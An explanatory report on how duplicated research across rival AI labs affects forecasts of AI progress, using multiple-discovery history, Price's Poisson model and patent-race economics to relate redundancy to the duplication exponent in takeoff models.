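# Duplicated research across rival AI labs and its effect on overall AI progress

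## What duplicated research is and why it matters for forecasts of AI progress

Duplicated research is effort that one group spends on a result another group already has or is about to have, where the second copy adds little. It occurs throughout science and technology, but it matters more than usual in artificial intelligence (AI) because a few rival companies do much of the leading work and keep many of their results secret. Suppose two of them each spend $100 million working out the same training method and tell nobody. Both now have better models to sell, but the second $100 million produced no new method. It gave society only some competition between the two companies and perhaps some reassurance that the method works.

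Safety teams at different companies end up repeating each other's work even when their employers aren't guarding commercial secrets. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, most unpublished safety research probably stays inside companies because writing it up takes time or because the improvement is small.

Forecasters usually estimate the speed of AI progress from the amount of research effort, a growing part of which now comes from AI systems. If much of that effort goes into results that someone else is also producing, a given number of researchers and chips yields less progress than forecasters would expect from the total. Nobody has measured what share of research is duplicated.

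### Ideas and goods

In most of the economy, you can double output by doing the same thing twice. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, a review of that economist's Nobel-winning work, gives the example of a computer factory, whose output can be doubled by building an identical one across the street and staffing it the same way. The second factory can use the same computer design because ideas are what economists call "nonrival", meaning that any number of people can use one at the same time. Since each idea needs inventing only once, doubling the inputs to research may not double its output. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams can do the same work, but two papers describing the same algorithm are worth no more than one.

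An example in *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) can be used to quantify the loss from duplicated research. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte hard disk drive. With a $10 million factory and 100 workers, it then makes 2 trillion megabytes of storage a year, and with two such factories it makes 4 trillion. If the engineers had spent 20,000 hours, they could have designed a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories would have made 6 trillion.

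Romer used these figures to explain economic growth, but they also illustrate duplication. Suppose two rival firms own one factory each, and each spends 10,000 hours developing the same 20-megabyte design. Together they use 20,000 engineering hours and make 4 trillion megabytes a year, a third less than if they had pooled their hours to design the better drive.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, give the standard explanation for why companies fund duplicated research. If two teams work on the same problem, society benefits equally no matter which team solves it or whether both do, setting costs aside. But each team cares a great deal about being the one to solve it, because most of the reward goes to the winner. A company without the new method may lose its customers to a company that has it, which is reason enough to fund work that adds nothing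 to the world's knowledge.

### Parallel discovery, replication and similar models

People use the word "duplication" for several different things, and the waste involved is not the same in each.

Parallel discovery means that two or more groups reach the same result independently. Carl Wilhelm Scheele discovered oxygen in 1772, and Joseph Priestley discovered it independently in 1774. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* uses this example to argue that oxygen had an enormous impact but Scheele's personal contribution was modest, since Priestley would have found it anyway. On these dates, Scheele's work brought the discovery forward by about two years, and some of Priestley's time was wasted. AI researchers who cannot tell what others will build anyway also risk what *Academia x Industry* (2026) calls "rediscovering the same innovations in parallel".

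Dasgupta and Maskin note that, in practice, co-discoverers almost always differ a little in timing, method or the quality of what they find. They also observe that historians seldom record the teams that tried the same problem and failed, so counting double discoveries understates the duplicated effort.

Replication starts later, once a group knows that a rival's result exists or roughly how it works. That knowledge alone helps a lot. Dasgupta and Maskin cite two historians of the transistor who judged that, by the end of 1947, perhaps twenty-five organizations could have built one just from knowing it was possible. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, gives more recent examples in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After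 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, several labs followed within months, some of them using several times less computing power for training.

Replicating a result can cost much less than discovering it, so counting every copy at the cost of the original would overstate the waste. But a follower still has to find out which details matter, and Epoch AI reports that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computing power for experiments than for the training runs that produce their released models. How much a follower saves depends on spillovers, the economists' term for knowledge that raises another group's productivity without that group paying for it. In AI, this knowledge spreads through published papers, gossip and researchers who change employers.

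Several companies also train similar models in parallel, each spending heavily on a model about as good as the others. A trained model is a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, so one of them might have been enough if ownership didn't matter. The companies repeat each other's computation, but they may not have repeated any research, because they could have used published methods or reached the same level in different ways.

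Similar test scores are weak evidence that two labs did the same research. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) describes a study of 809 language models released from 2022 to 2025, in which scale alone explained 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Two models may therefore score about the same mainly because their labs had similar budgets.

### When repetition is worth paying for

Dasgupta and Maskin claim that a second discovery adds no value, but they make an exception for independent confirmation. A finding is more trustworthy when two groups reach it separately, and this matters in AI research because a training trick can work in one company's code and fail in another's.

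Repeating research also builds skill, which is harder to copy than a design. Romer points out that training a second person to add costs as much as training the first, while a photocopier can reproduce a design for almost nothing. Engineers learn how a rival's method works by rebuilding it, so some of the spending that looks like duplicated research pays for their training.

The most general argument for parallel work is insurance. Society's payoff from two projects with outcomes x₁ and x₂ is, in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, max{x₁, x₂}: it gets the better of the two and discards the other. What the second project is worth then depends on how closely its fortunes track those of the first. Take two teams, each with a 50% chance of success:

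- If their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 75% of the time, so the second team has added 25 percentage points.
- If both follow the same approach and succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 50% and the second team has added nothing.
- If exactly one of two approaches can work, nobody knows which, and each team takes a different one, success is certain.

In the independent case, both teams succeed a quarter of the time. An observer who looked only at the outcome would see the same problem solved twice and might call it waste, although funding both teams could have been the right decision. This makes it hard to infer wasted effort from repeated results. The probability model in *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* justifies some duplication as insurance against failure, but competing firms in the model can still duplicate too much.

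### What forecasters need to know about AI research

A frontier lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains models at or near the best current capability. There are few of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts five labs at the frontier of computing power in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI.

These labs spend heavily on research compute, the computing power used for experiments, data generation and training rather than for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to various kinds of exploration. The estimate covers one company in one year, but if the split is typical, most of the money that duplication could waste is spent searching for methods. The split also explains why a lab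 that learns what worked for another could spend a fraction of what the first lab spent.

The labs' search for better methods produces algorithmic progress, which lets the same computing power yield a better model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures this progress by how fast the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. Its best estimate is a factor of about 10 per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Much of the gain may come from better training data. The interval is too wide to infer from the pace of progress how much duplicated research slows it.

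Takeoff models are quantitative models of how fast AI improves once AI systems do much of the research. They center on a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and list frictions that could slow it, including the possibility that additional researchers duplicate each other's efforts.

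### The research production function

Most takeoff modelers borrow an equation from growth economics, the research production function. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, trace it to work by Charles Jones in 1995. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, it reads:

growth rate of A = A^(−β) × E^λ

A is the level of technology. For AI it usually stands for how efficiently the available methods turn computing power into capability. The left-hand side is the proportional growth rate of A, say in percent per year.

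E is research effort, which simple versions measure by counting researchers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), effort combines research compute with cognitive labor, whether human or artificial. Either way, effort is hard to measure, partly because ideas spill over from other fields. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill tried counting papers on language processing, but that leaves out ideas such as residual connections, which came to language models largely from computer vision research.

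β, the difficulty exponent, expresses how quickly further progress gets harder as the field advances. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes an estimate of 3.1 for the aggregate economy from 1930 to 2015. At that value, each doubling of the technology level cuts the growth that a fixed research effort can deliver by a factor of about 8.6. The estimate rests on the assumption that λ equals 1.

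λ is the duplication exponent. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the rate by only 41%, and it takes four times the effort to double it. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes", and takeoff modelers call it the parallelization penalty. The second name is a useful reminder that λ also absorbs losses with no duplication in them, such as steps that researchers have to do in sequence.

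For progress to continue at a steady rate, β times the growth rate of A must equal λ times the growth rate of E. Each percent of growth in effort can therefore sustain r = λ/β percent growth in technology. If AI does the research, so that E rises in proportion to A, the right-hand side of the equation becomes A^(λ−β). Every advance then speeds up the next one if λ exceeds β, but progress slows if λ is smaller.

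Published estimates are close enough to this threshold that duplication could decide the outcome. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a richer model with two such ratios, both of which must exceed 1 for a self-sustaining acceleration. The lower one, for the efficiency of automated researchers, is estimated at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This ratio is proportional to λ, so if automated researchers hindered each other enough to lower λ by a tenth from its historical value, the estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.96.

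### Five labs that do the work of three

λ describes how the losses grow as effort grows. It gives no direct answer to a simpler question: how much of today's effort is repetition? For that it helps to define the useful fraction, u, as the share of all research effort that produces results nobody else produces, counting the first copy of a repeated result as useful.

Take N labs of equal size, each supplying effort L. All of the first lab's work counts. Each further lab spends a share d of its effort on results that others find as well, and only the remainder counts. Effective effort is then

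L × [1 + (N − 1)(1 − d)]

With five labs and d = 0.5, this comes to L × [1 + 4 × 0.5] = 3L, so the five labs do the work of three and u is 60%. They do the work of four labs at d = 0.25 and of one lab at d = 1. If d stays at 0.5, u falls from 75% with two labs to 55% with ten, and it approaches 50% as more labs join.

Here d is an illustrative quantity that nobody has measured. The formula is also greatly simplified. Real labs differ in size, a latecomer probably repeats more existing work than the second entrant did, and the formula leaves out the value of duplicated work as insurance or as a check on results.

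A low u does not by itself reduce the growth that a forecaster should expect. Suppose u is 60% today and total effort grows tenfold. If u stays at 60%, effective effort also grows tenfold, and a forecaster who fitted the equation to past progress has already accounted for the loss. If u falls to 30%, effective effort grows only fivefold, as it would with a λ of about 0.7. Discounting effort by u and also lowering λ for the same duplication would count it twice. Forecasters therefore need to know whether u will rise or fall as labs and automated researchers multiply. Most takeoff models cannot represent that change because they treat the world's labs as a single developer.

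## Counting discoveries made more than once, 1922 to the 1980s

The first systematic evidence on duplicated research came from sociologists who wanted to know whether science depends on great individuals. In 1922 William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Examples include calculus and sunspots, for which they name four discoverers, all in 1611. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a culture has the knowledge and tools it requires, so losing any one inventor would change little.

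Their list shows that duplication happens, often in important work. But we can't use it to estimate what share of research is duplicated, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. A modern database of twin discoveries has a similar problem. Clancy explains in *How common is independent discovery?* that it includes only papers that are cited often enough, and cited together, so it is a poor guide to how likely independent discovery is.

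### Merton's claim that duplication is normal

In *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), Columbia University sociologist Robert K. Merton called a discovery a "multiple" if several people made it independently and a "singleton" if it happened only once. His sample contained 264 multiples. Of these, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, and the other 17 had between five and nine.

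Merton thought that singletons were the exceptions that needed explaining. In his view every discovery is potentially a multiple, and many look like singletons only because one group published first and the others stopped. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts his example of Henry Cavendish, who left many discoveries unpublished. They remained unknown after his death until other scientists made them again. If Cavendish had published them, historians might now list them as his alone.

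Scientists also behave as if they expect rivals to make the same discovery first. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) cites a survey in which leading American scientists named rivalry as their main motivation after curiosity. It also describes an information exchange intended partly to spare biologists the distress of having a manuscript ready to send and then finding that someone else had already done the work.

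The claim is hard to refute, since a defender can call any singleton a multiple that publication interrupted. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis". Interrupted work still matters for measuring duplicated effort, because a team that is nine-tenths finished when a rival publishes has done most of the work of a second discovery but never appears on a list of multiples.

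Merton thought that several attempts at the same problem could be worthwhile if the problem was hard and important. He conceded that duplication might be wasteful for routine problems, which any scientist who works on them seriously can solve. A published finding can also go unnoticed until someone rediscovers it, so a second discovery makes it more likely that other scientists will use the result. Merton suggested looking for an optimum amount of redundancy, at which one more attempt would barely raise the chance of success, but he admitted that he did not know how to calculate it.

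### Price's chance model

In his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science*, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men reaching into a tree with 1,000 apples, each grabbing one at random. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. In this simple model, the apples stand for results that scientists could find with existing knowledge, and the hands stand for successful research efforts.

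Suppose there are N findable results and research produces H hits, counting every copy. The average number of hits per result is m = H/N. If each hit lands at random, regardless of where the others landed, and N is large, then the number of hits k on any one result follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

This is the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. With 1,000 results and m = 1, it gives the numbers in the last column below.

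| Independent discoverers | Merton's sample | Price's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unknown | 368 |
| 1 | unknown | 368 |
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The match is good for doublets and quadruplets, fair for triplets and poor beyond that. Both columns contain 264 multiples because 1,000 apples were chosen, so only the proportions are a test of the model.

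The model also gives the share of successes that are redundant. A result gets no hits with probability e^(−m), so researchers find N × (1 − e^(−m)) distinct results. They need N × m hits to do so. Dividing the first number by the second gives the share of hits that add something new, and the rest are copies:

redundant share = 1 − (1 − e^(−m))/m

This is 37% at m = 1 and 57% at m = 2. If every hit takes the same resources, and failed attempts rise in proportion to successful ones, the useful fraction u is 63% at m = 1 and 43% at m = 2.

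Forecasters also need to know what happens when effort grows. The next hit is new only if it lands on a result nobody has found, which has probability e^(−m). The average hit so far has produced (1 − e^(−m))/m distinct results. Dividing the marginal yield by the average yield gives the elasticity, the percentage increase in distinct results from 1% more effort:

elasticity = m × e^(−m) / (1 − e^(−m))

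The elasticity is 0.58 at m = 1 and 0.31 at m = 2. If progress is proportional to the number of distinct results, the elasticity is a local value of λ, the duplication exponent. It changes as effort grows, whereas λ is constant in the research production function.

| Average hits per result (m) | Findable results found | Redundant share of successes | Local λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 39% | 21% | 0.77 |
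| 1 | 63% | 37% | 0.58 |
| 2 | 86% | 57% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 0.16 |

Doubling effort from m = 1 to m = 2 raises the number of distinct results by 37%. A forecaster who fitted a constant exponent to that doubling would get a λ of about 0.45 and overestimate the gain from the next doubling.

All of this assumes the number of apples stays fixed. If discoveries open up new problems and N grows as fast as effort, m stays the same and the duplication penalty disappears, although the redundant share is as high as before. λ therefore depends on whether effort is growing faster than the supply of solvable problems.

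The model can also be used to answer Merton's question about optimum redundancy. A funder who cannot steer researchers toward unsolved problems should keep paying for hits until the expected value of the next one (the chance that it is new times the value of a new result) falls to the cost of a hit. If a new result is worth five times that cost, the funder should stop at m = 1.6. About half of all hits would then be duplicates, but spending less would leave society worse off.

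### How well the model fits

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton describes his tests of data on multiples in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of his publications with summaries. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in the frequencies of multiples collected by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. In 1979 he analyzed 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to check whether the distribution also held within disciplines, and how a scientist's eminence related to taking part in multiples and to making the discovery first. Chance explained the data best, and the second-best explanation was that discoveries are "in the air" at a given time.

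These fits count against Merton's claim that multiples are the normal case. At m = 1, about 58% of the results found at all are found only once. Simonton estimated in a 1986 paper that nobody found over one third of results, which implies that m was below 1.1. In Price's model, the redundant share of successes would then be less than about 39%, and the local λ would be above 0.55.

But Merton's own counts fit a single value of m less well than this suggests. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triplets to doublets is m/3, the ratio of quadruplets to triplets is m/4, and the ratio of quintuplets to quadruplets is m/5. Merton's counts, which include six quintuplets, give an m of 0.85 from the first ratio, 1.3 from the second and 1.8 from the third. Historians may have missed many doublets. Simonton thought that they had greatly undercounted multiples, especially those with few discoverers.

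Another explanation is that some problems attract far more attention than others. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found a longer tail than the Poisson model allows in Merton's sample, in a collection of 1,434 multiples that they credit to Simonton, and in citation data on 12,564 influential papers. In the citation data, they counted papers as multiples if each had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. This is a loose test of whether papers made the same discovery, and the index behind it can hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other, according to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025). However, the long tail also appears in the historical samples, which don't depend on the index.

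Unequal attention increases duplication. If half of all findable results get 0.2 hits on average and the other half get 1.8, the overall average is still 1, but the redundant share rises from 37% to 49%. If effort then grows in the same proportions, the local λ is 0.45 instead of 0.58.

### Communication between discoverers

Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that discoveries of the same thing are not independent, because scientists communicate. Once one scientist publishes, the others tend to stop. They proposed a "negative contagious" Poisson distribution, in which each discovery lowers the chance of another.

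Simonton replied in 1986 that their distribution becomes the ordinary Poisson when there is no contagion. He estimated the effect from his own data, Merton's, and Ogburn and Thomas's, and found that it was small and ran opposite to their claim, with one discovery making repeats slightly more likely. But positive contagion produces the same pattern of counts as some problems getting more attention than others, so unequal attention could be hiding a real tendency for publication to stop rivals.

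The timing of duplicate discoveries suggests that communication matters. Simonton (2018) reports in *Is isolation or networking the pathway to genius?* that the average gap between duplicates fell from about 86 years in the 16th century to about 2 years in the 20th. He attributes this to faster publication, which leaves less time for someone to repeat a discovery unknowingly. AI labs that keep their methods secret leave more time for this, and in this respect they resemble Price's blindfolded men more than scientists who publish do.

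Publication doesn't always prevent duplication, though. *Re-inventing Willis* traces a family of statistical models that researchers kept rediscovering in different fields. Udny Yule published one in 1925, Enrico Fermi rediscovered it in 1949, and Bernardo Huberman and Lada Adamic did the same in 1999.

### Results that nobody found

Lists of multiples omit both singletons and results with no discoverer, which Simonton calls "nulltons". In another 1986 paper, he ran six simulations of discovery. Some let the supply of results run out, some let researchers learn of each other's successes and failures, and some made certain results easier to find. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and higher multiples, but different numbers of nulltons.

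That is a serious problem for estimating λ from historical lists. In Price's model, the share of results nobody has found is also the chance that the next hit is new. If lists of multiples can't show how many findable results remain, they can't show how much additional effort would achieve. The values of λ derived above hold only if Price's assumptions are correct.

### What counts as the same discovery

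Any count of multiples also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same, and how little the discoverers must have known of each other's work. Simonton gives the example of the achromatic lens, which reduces color distortion in telescopes. Chester Moore Hall devised one by 1728 and kept it secret. John Dollond, who patented the lens in 1758, had learned that Hall's existed and worked out how to make it. Dollond's work was closer to replication, though some historians have listed the lens as an independent double invention.

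Other pairs were independent but not very similar. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Simonton argues that Newton's version was so cumbersome that it held back English mathematics for more than a century, and students today learn Leibniz's. Counting the two as one result treats Leibniz's work as redundant, although his version was more useful. *Re-inventing Willis* applies a stricter rule and counts a rediscovery only when someone reaches the same result by the same mathematical route. Almost every model in its table was still discovered at least twice, but these models were chosen to illustrate rediscovery, so they are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

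In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2012), the legal scholar Mark Lemley revisited the historical cases and concluded that almost every significant invention had come from two or more independent teams at nearly the same time. In the case of the telephone, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray went to the US Patent Office on the same day. Famous inventions are a biased sample, however, because the most important problems usually attract the most people. Lemley's conclusion may therefore be right for inventions like the telephone but greatly overstate how often ordinary research is duplicated.

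Lemley criticized the usual justification for patents, that inventors need a reward to produce what society would otherwise lack. If a rival would have had the same invention within months, society gains very little by granting a twenty-year monopoly. He thought patents might be easier to defend as prizes in a race, since competition for them could bring inventions sooner even when several teams are working on the same thing.

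## Patent-race theory and when rival research is wasted, 1979 to 2021

Since the late 1970s, economists had been modeling races like the ones Lemley described to find out how much is wasted when several firms chase the same invention and only one wins. In the simplest version of the model, the losers' spending isn't wasted, because four firms racing each other spend no more in total than one firm working alone, and they finish four times as fast.

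### The basic race

Suppose n firms are working on the same invention. The first to finish wins a prize worth V, such as the profits from a patent, and the others get nothing. Each firm has a constant success rate of h per year, meaning that in any short period Δt it finishes with probability h × Δt, however long it has been trying. A firm working alone therefore takes 1/h years on average.

If the firms' chances are independent, their success rates add up. The first success then comes after 1/(nh) years on average. Now let each firm pay c a year until somebody wins. Together they pay nc a year, so

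expected total running cost = nc × 1/(nh) = c/h

Expected total spending does not depend on the number of firms. If each firm has a success rate of h = 0.5 per year and spends c = $1 billion a year, one firm takes an average of two years and spends $2 billion, while four firms take an average of six months and spend the same total.

Three of the four firms end up with nothing, but their work wasn't repetition. The invention takes two firm-years of attempts on average, and those attempts cost the same whether one firm makes them in sequence or four firms make them in parallel. Quadrupling the effort quadruples the rate of progress, so the duplication exponent λ is 1. A historian would be wrong to infer that most of the effort was redundant because three teams failed for every one that succeeded.

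The costs cancel only because joining the race is free, each firm works at a fixed speed and cost, the firms' chances of success are independent, and all they can learn from each other is that the race is over. When any of these conditions fails, rivalry wastes money.

### Up-front costs and too many racers

Suppose each firm must also pay $1 billion before it can start, perhaps to build a laboratory. One firm then spends $3 billion on average, and four together spend $6 billion. The three extra firms add $3 billion in spending and bring the invention forward by 18 months.

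Whether that is a good bargain depends on what the invention is worth and how costly delay is. If a firm's rivals have a combined success rate of a, the interest rate is r and the up-front cost is F, the firm's expected profit is

(Vh − c)/(a + h + r) − F

Suppose the prize is $10 billion, which is also the invention's full value to society, and the interest rate is 5%. The net value to society, shown in the last column below, is then the sum of all the firms' profits. That column discounts future amounts, but the cost columns do not.

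| Firms | Expected wait | Running costs | Up-front costs | Net value to society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 years | $2 billion | $1 billion | $6.3 billion |
| 2 | 1 year | $2 billion | $2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 4 | 6 months | $2 billion | $4 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 7 | 3.4 months | $2 billion | $7 billion | $0.9 billion |

In this example, society does best with one firm. A second would be worth having only if the up-front cost were below about $350 million. But firms keep entering as long as they expect a profit, so seven enter. Each entrant counts its whole chance of winning as a gain, although most of that chance is taken from the firms already racing.

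A larger prize widens the gap between the best number of firms and the number that would enter. At $100 billion, the best number is three, but 97 would enter. The best number grows roughly with the square root of the prize, because each additional firm saves less time than the one before, while the number that enter grows roughly in proportion to the prize.

### Whether rivals make each firm spend more

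Firms in these examples can only choose whether to enter. In the models that founded the field, they also choose how much to spend. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm makes a single payment x at the start, which buys it a success rate of h(x). He found that each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, but the first success still comes sooner because more firms are trying. Each firm also spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances.

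Loury found that if returns to research spending rise at first and diminish later, too many firms enter, and entry continues until no firm expects a profit. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, similarly found that competition in research increases innovation, possibly beyond the social optimum.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that firms pay a fixed amount to enter and then a yearly running cost until one of them wins. This reverses Loury's first result, so each firm spends more when it has more rivals. Loury's conclusions about overspending and excess entry still hold.

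A numerical example makes the disagreement easier to see. Let h(x) = 0.5√x, with x in billions of dollars, and keep the $10 billion prize and the 5% interest rate. Solving both models for two and four firms gives:

| Model | Firms | Each firm's choice | Expected wait | Each firm's expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loury | 2 | $1.25 billion at the start | 11 months | $1.25 billion |
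| Loury | 4 | $0.92 billion at the start | 6 months | $0.92 billion |
| Lee and Wilde | 2 | $2.9 billion a year | 7 months | $1.7 billion |
| Lee and Wilde | 4 | $4.6 billion a year | 3 months | $1.1 billion |

The totals for Lee and Wilde leave out the entry fee, which doesn't affect how fast a firm chooses to spend.

In Loury's model, a firm pays the full cost of its research even if a rival wins, so having more rivals makes it more likely that an additional dollar goes into a race the firm will lose. In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm stops spending when a rival wins, so a firm facing many rivals expects to pay its higher annual cost for only a short time. Working slowly to save money is also riskier for a firm with rivals, because it will probably lose the prize rather than just get it later.

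The two results are more similar than they appear, because in this example each firm's expected total spending falls in both models when the number of firms rises from two to four. Lee and Wilde's firms spend faster, but the race ends sooner.

An AI lab that can move its researchers and chips to another problem as soon as a rival succeeds is like a firm in Lee and Wilde's model. If the lab has paid for equipment or data that are useful only for the abandoned project, it is closer to a firm in Loury's.

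In both models, firms choose their spending once and for all. The doctoral thesis *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) also studied races with several stages, in which firms can see who is ahead and respond. Firms compete hardest when they are close together, and effort drops once one has a clear lead. In a related model without uncertainty, the follower gives up if it is far enough behind. Parallel effort should therefore be greatest among labs that are nearly level.

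### Diminishing returns inside each firm

The formula h(x) = 0.5√x assumes diminishing returns. A firm that quadruples its annual budget only doubles its success rate, so the exponent λ is 0.5 when research grows this way. If four firms, each with the original budget, replace one, the combined success rate quadruples and λ is 1. The λ a forecaster should use can therefore depend on whether research effort grows through more labs or larger ones.

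Diminishing returns also make faster research more expensive. In Lee and Wilde's four-firm race, the firms spend an average of $4.3 billion in total before one succeeds. A planner in charge of the same four firms would have each spend about $110 million a year. The invention would take 18 months instead of three but cost about $660 million. Leaving out entry fees, its net value to society would be $8.7 billion instead of $5.6 billion.

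The race therefore destroys about 35% of the attainable value, even though no firm repeated another's work. The loss depends on how much delay matters. At an interest rate of 50%, waiting greatly reduces the value, so the planner would hurry too and the race would destroy only 21%.

### Rivals that choose the same approach

Loury assumed that firms' chances of success are independent, as did Lee and Wilde. Dasgupta and Maskin found both this assumption and its opposite, that all approaches succeed or fail together, unsatisfactory. In their own model, two firms choose projects along a line, and the closer together the projects are, the more correlated their outcomes. Unusual projects cost more or are less likely to succeed.

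Dasgupta and Maskin found that competing firms choose projects that are too similar. To see why, suppose that a standard approach has a 40% chance of working and an alternative has a 20% chance, independent of the first. Both cost the same. The prize is $10 billion, and if both firms succeed, each is equally likely to win it.

Firm A uses the standard approach. If firm B copies it, they succeed or fail together, and each expects $2 billion. If B tries the alternative, it expects only $1.6 billion, so it copies A. But the alternative would have raised the chance that at least one firm succeeds from 40% to 52%. It would also have raised A's expected winnings to $3.6 billion, because A would more often have been the only winner, and B has no reason to take that gain into account.

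"Duplicated research" usually means this kind of waste. Here λ for the second firm's effort is zero. Dasgupta and Maskin called their conclusion tentative and proved it for two firms and particular classes of projects. They still thought it applied to academics, whose projects they described as "far too similar".

They also found that, under fairly broad conditions, rival firms take too much risk. Because only the best result pays, a firm gains from a project with a wide spread of outcomes even if its average is no better. Dasgupta and Stiglitz, however, had found that the market may take too little risk. The theory therefore predicts more clearly that rivals' projects will be too similar than that they will be too cautious or too risky.

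Correlation can also discourage firms from entering. Vickers found that fewer firms stay active as rivals' uncertainties become more closely correlated, although under some conditions the remaining firms try harder. This limits waste only if firms know they are following the same approach. In Gabrovski's *Coordination Frictions and Economic Growth* (2018), firms choose among scarce research projects without coordinating, so several can end up on the same project by accident.

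### Secrecy about successes and failures

In the basic race, every firm stops once one wins, because the winner's patent discloses the result and bars the others from using it. If the winner instead keeps its success secret, each of the other firms carries on until it succeeds too. With h = 0.5 and c = $1 billion, on average the first success still comes after six months, but each of the four firms now spends $2 billion. Of the $8 billion total, $6 billion pays for three more copies of the same result, so the useful fraction u falls to 25%.

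That is an extreme case, because a rival's product often reveals that a method exists, and the other firms can then replicate it more cheaply. The longer a lab can use a new method without anyone noticing, the closer the total gets to $8 billion.

Hidden failures also waste effort, but the basic patent-race model can't capture this waste because it assumes a constant success rate, which means nobody learns from failing. Suppose instead that exactly one of ten possible approaches works, and each approach takes a team one month to test.

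- One team working alone needs 5.5 tests on average.
- Four teams that share their failures never test the same approach twice. They need 6.8 tests on average and finish in 1.8 months. The small excess over 5.5 comes from tests that were running alongside the successful one.
- Four teams that hide their failures, each testing the approaches in random order, need 10.1 tests and 2.5 months.

Secrecy therefore adds almost half to the number of tests and makes the search slower.

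Hopenhayn and Squintani note in *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) that competing innovators often must complete the same intermediate steps while concealing their progress from each other. Doubling the number of competitors then usually less than doubles the rate of discovery. If every firm must spend a year on the same preparatory work before its real search begins, each additional firm repeats that year, and sharing the results would avoid most of the repetition.

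### Crowding into the same problems

The models so far have a single prize. In practice, firms also choose which problems to work on, and later papers found that they crowd into the most attractive ones even when the total number of researchers is fixed.

Hopenhayn and Squintani begin with two researchers and two problems. One researcher working alone on a problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. Suppose the problems are worth $3 billion and $1.5 billion, and the first researcher is working on the more valuable one. A second researcher who joins the first raises the chance of success by only 1/8, which adds $375 million in expected value. Working on the other problem instead would add about $560 million.

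But researchers are paid according to the average, not what they add. By joining the more valuable problem, the second researcher gets $750 million, half of an expected $1.5 billion. So both work on it, and the expected value of their research is $1.5 billion instead of $1.69 billion.

This loss is moderate. In a version of the model with many problems, where researchers cannot switch problems after theirs is solved, the best allocation is at most about 20% more valuable than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani find much larger losses when researchers can switch at a cost, because after each discovery the researchers who lost the race must pay to start on another problem. With problem values drawn from estimates of what patents are worth, competition delivers about 28% of the attainable value for one value of the switching cost, falling toward 17% as that cost approaches zero.

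In the long-run version of the model behind these figures, the competitive market and the planner solve the same flow of problems, so the rate of discovery is the same. The entire loss consists of switching costs, which researchers incur more often in the competitive market because more of them crowd onto valuable problems. The 17% figure is also fragile, since the competitive outcome is efficient if switching costs are exactly zero and researchers do not get in each other's way. But as switching costs fall, the crowds grow in proportion, so the total spent on switching does not shrink until those costs reach zero.

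Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, modeled a different distortion, in which firms race toward easy projects of lower value because a quick win takes business from rivals. Firms working on the same project in the model do not hinder each other, so the loss comes entirely from pursuing projects in the wrong order.

In a later paper, *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation*, Bryan, Lemus and Marshall (2022) explain the mechanism using a vaccine and a drug for the same disease. They suppose that the vaccine is worth 10 if it comes first, that the drug is worth 6 if it comes first, and that whichever comes second loses half its value. Developing the vaccine first then yields a total of 13 (10 + 3), compared with 11 (6 + 5) for developing the drug first.

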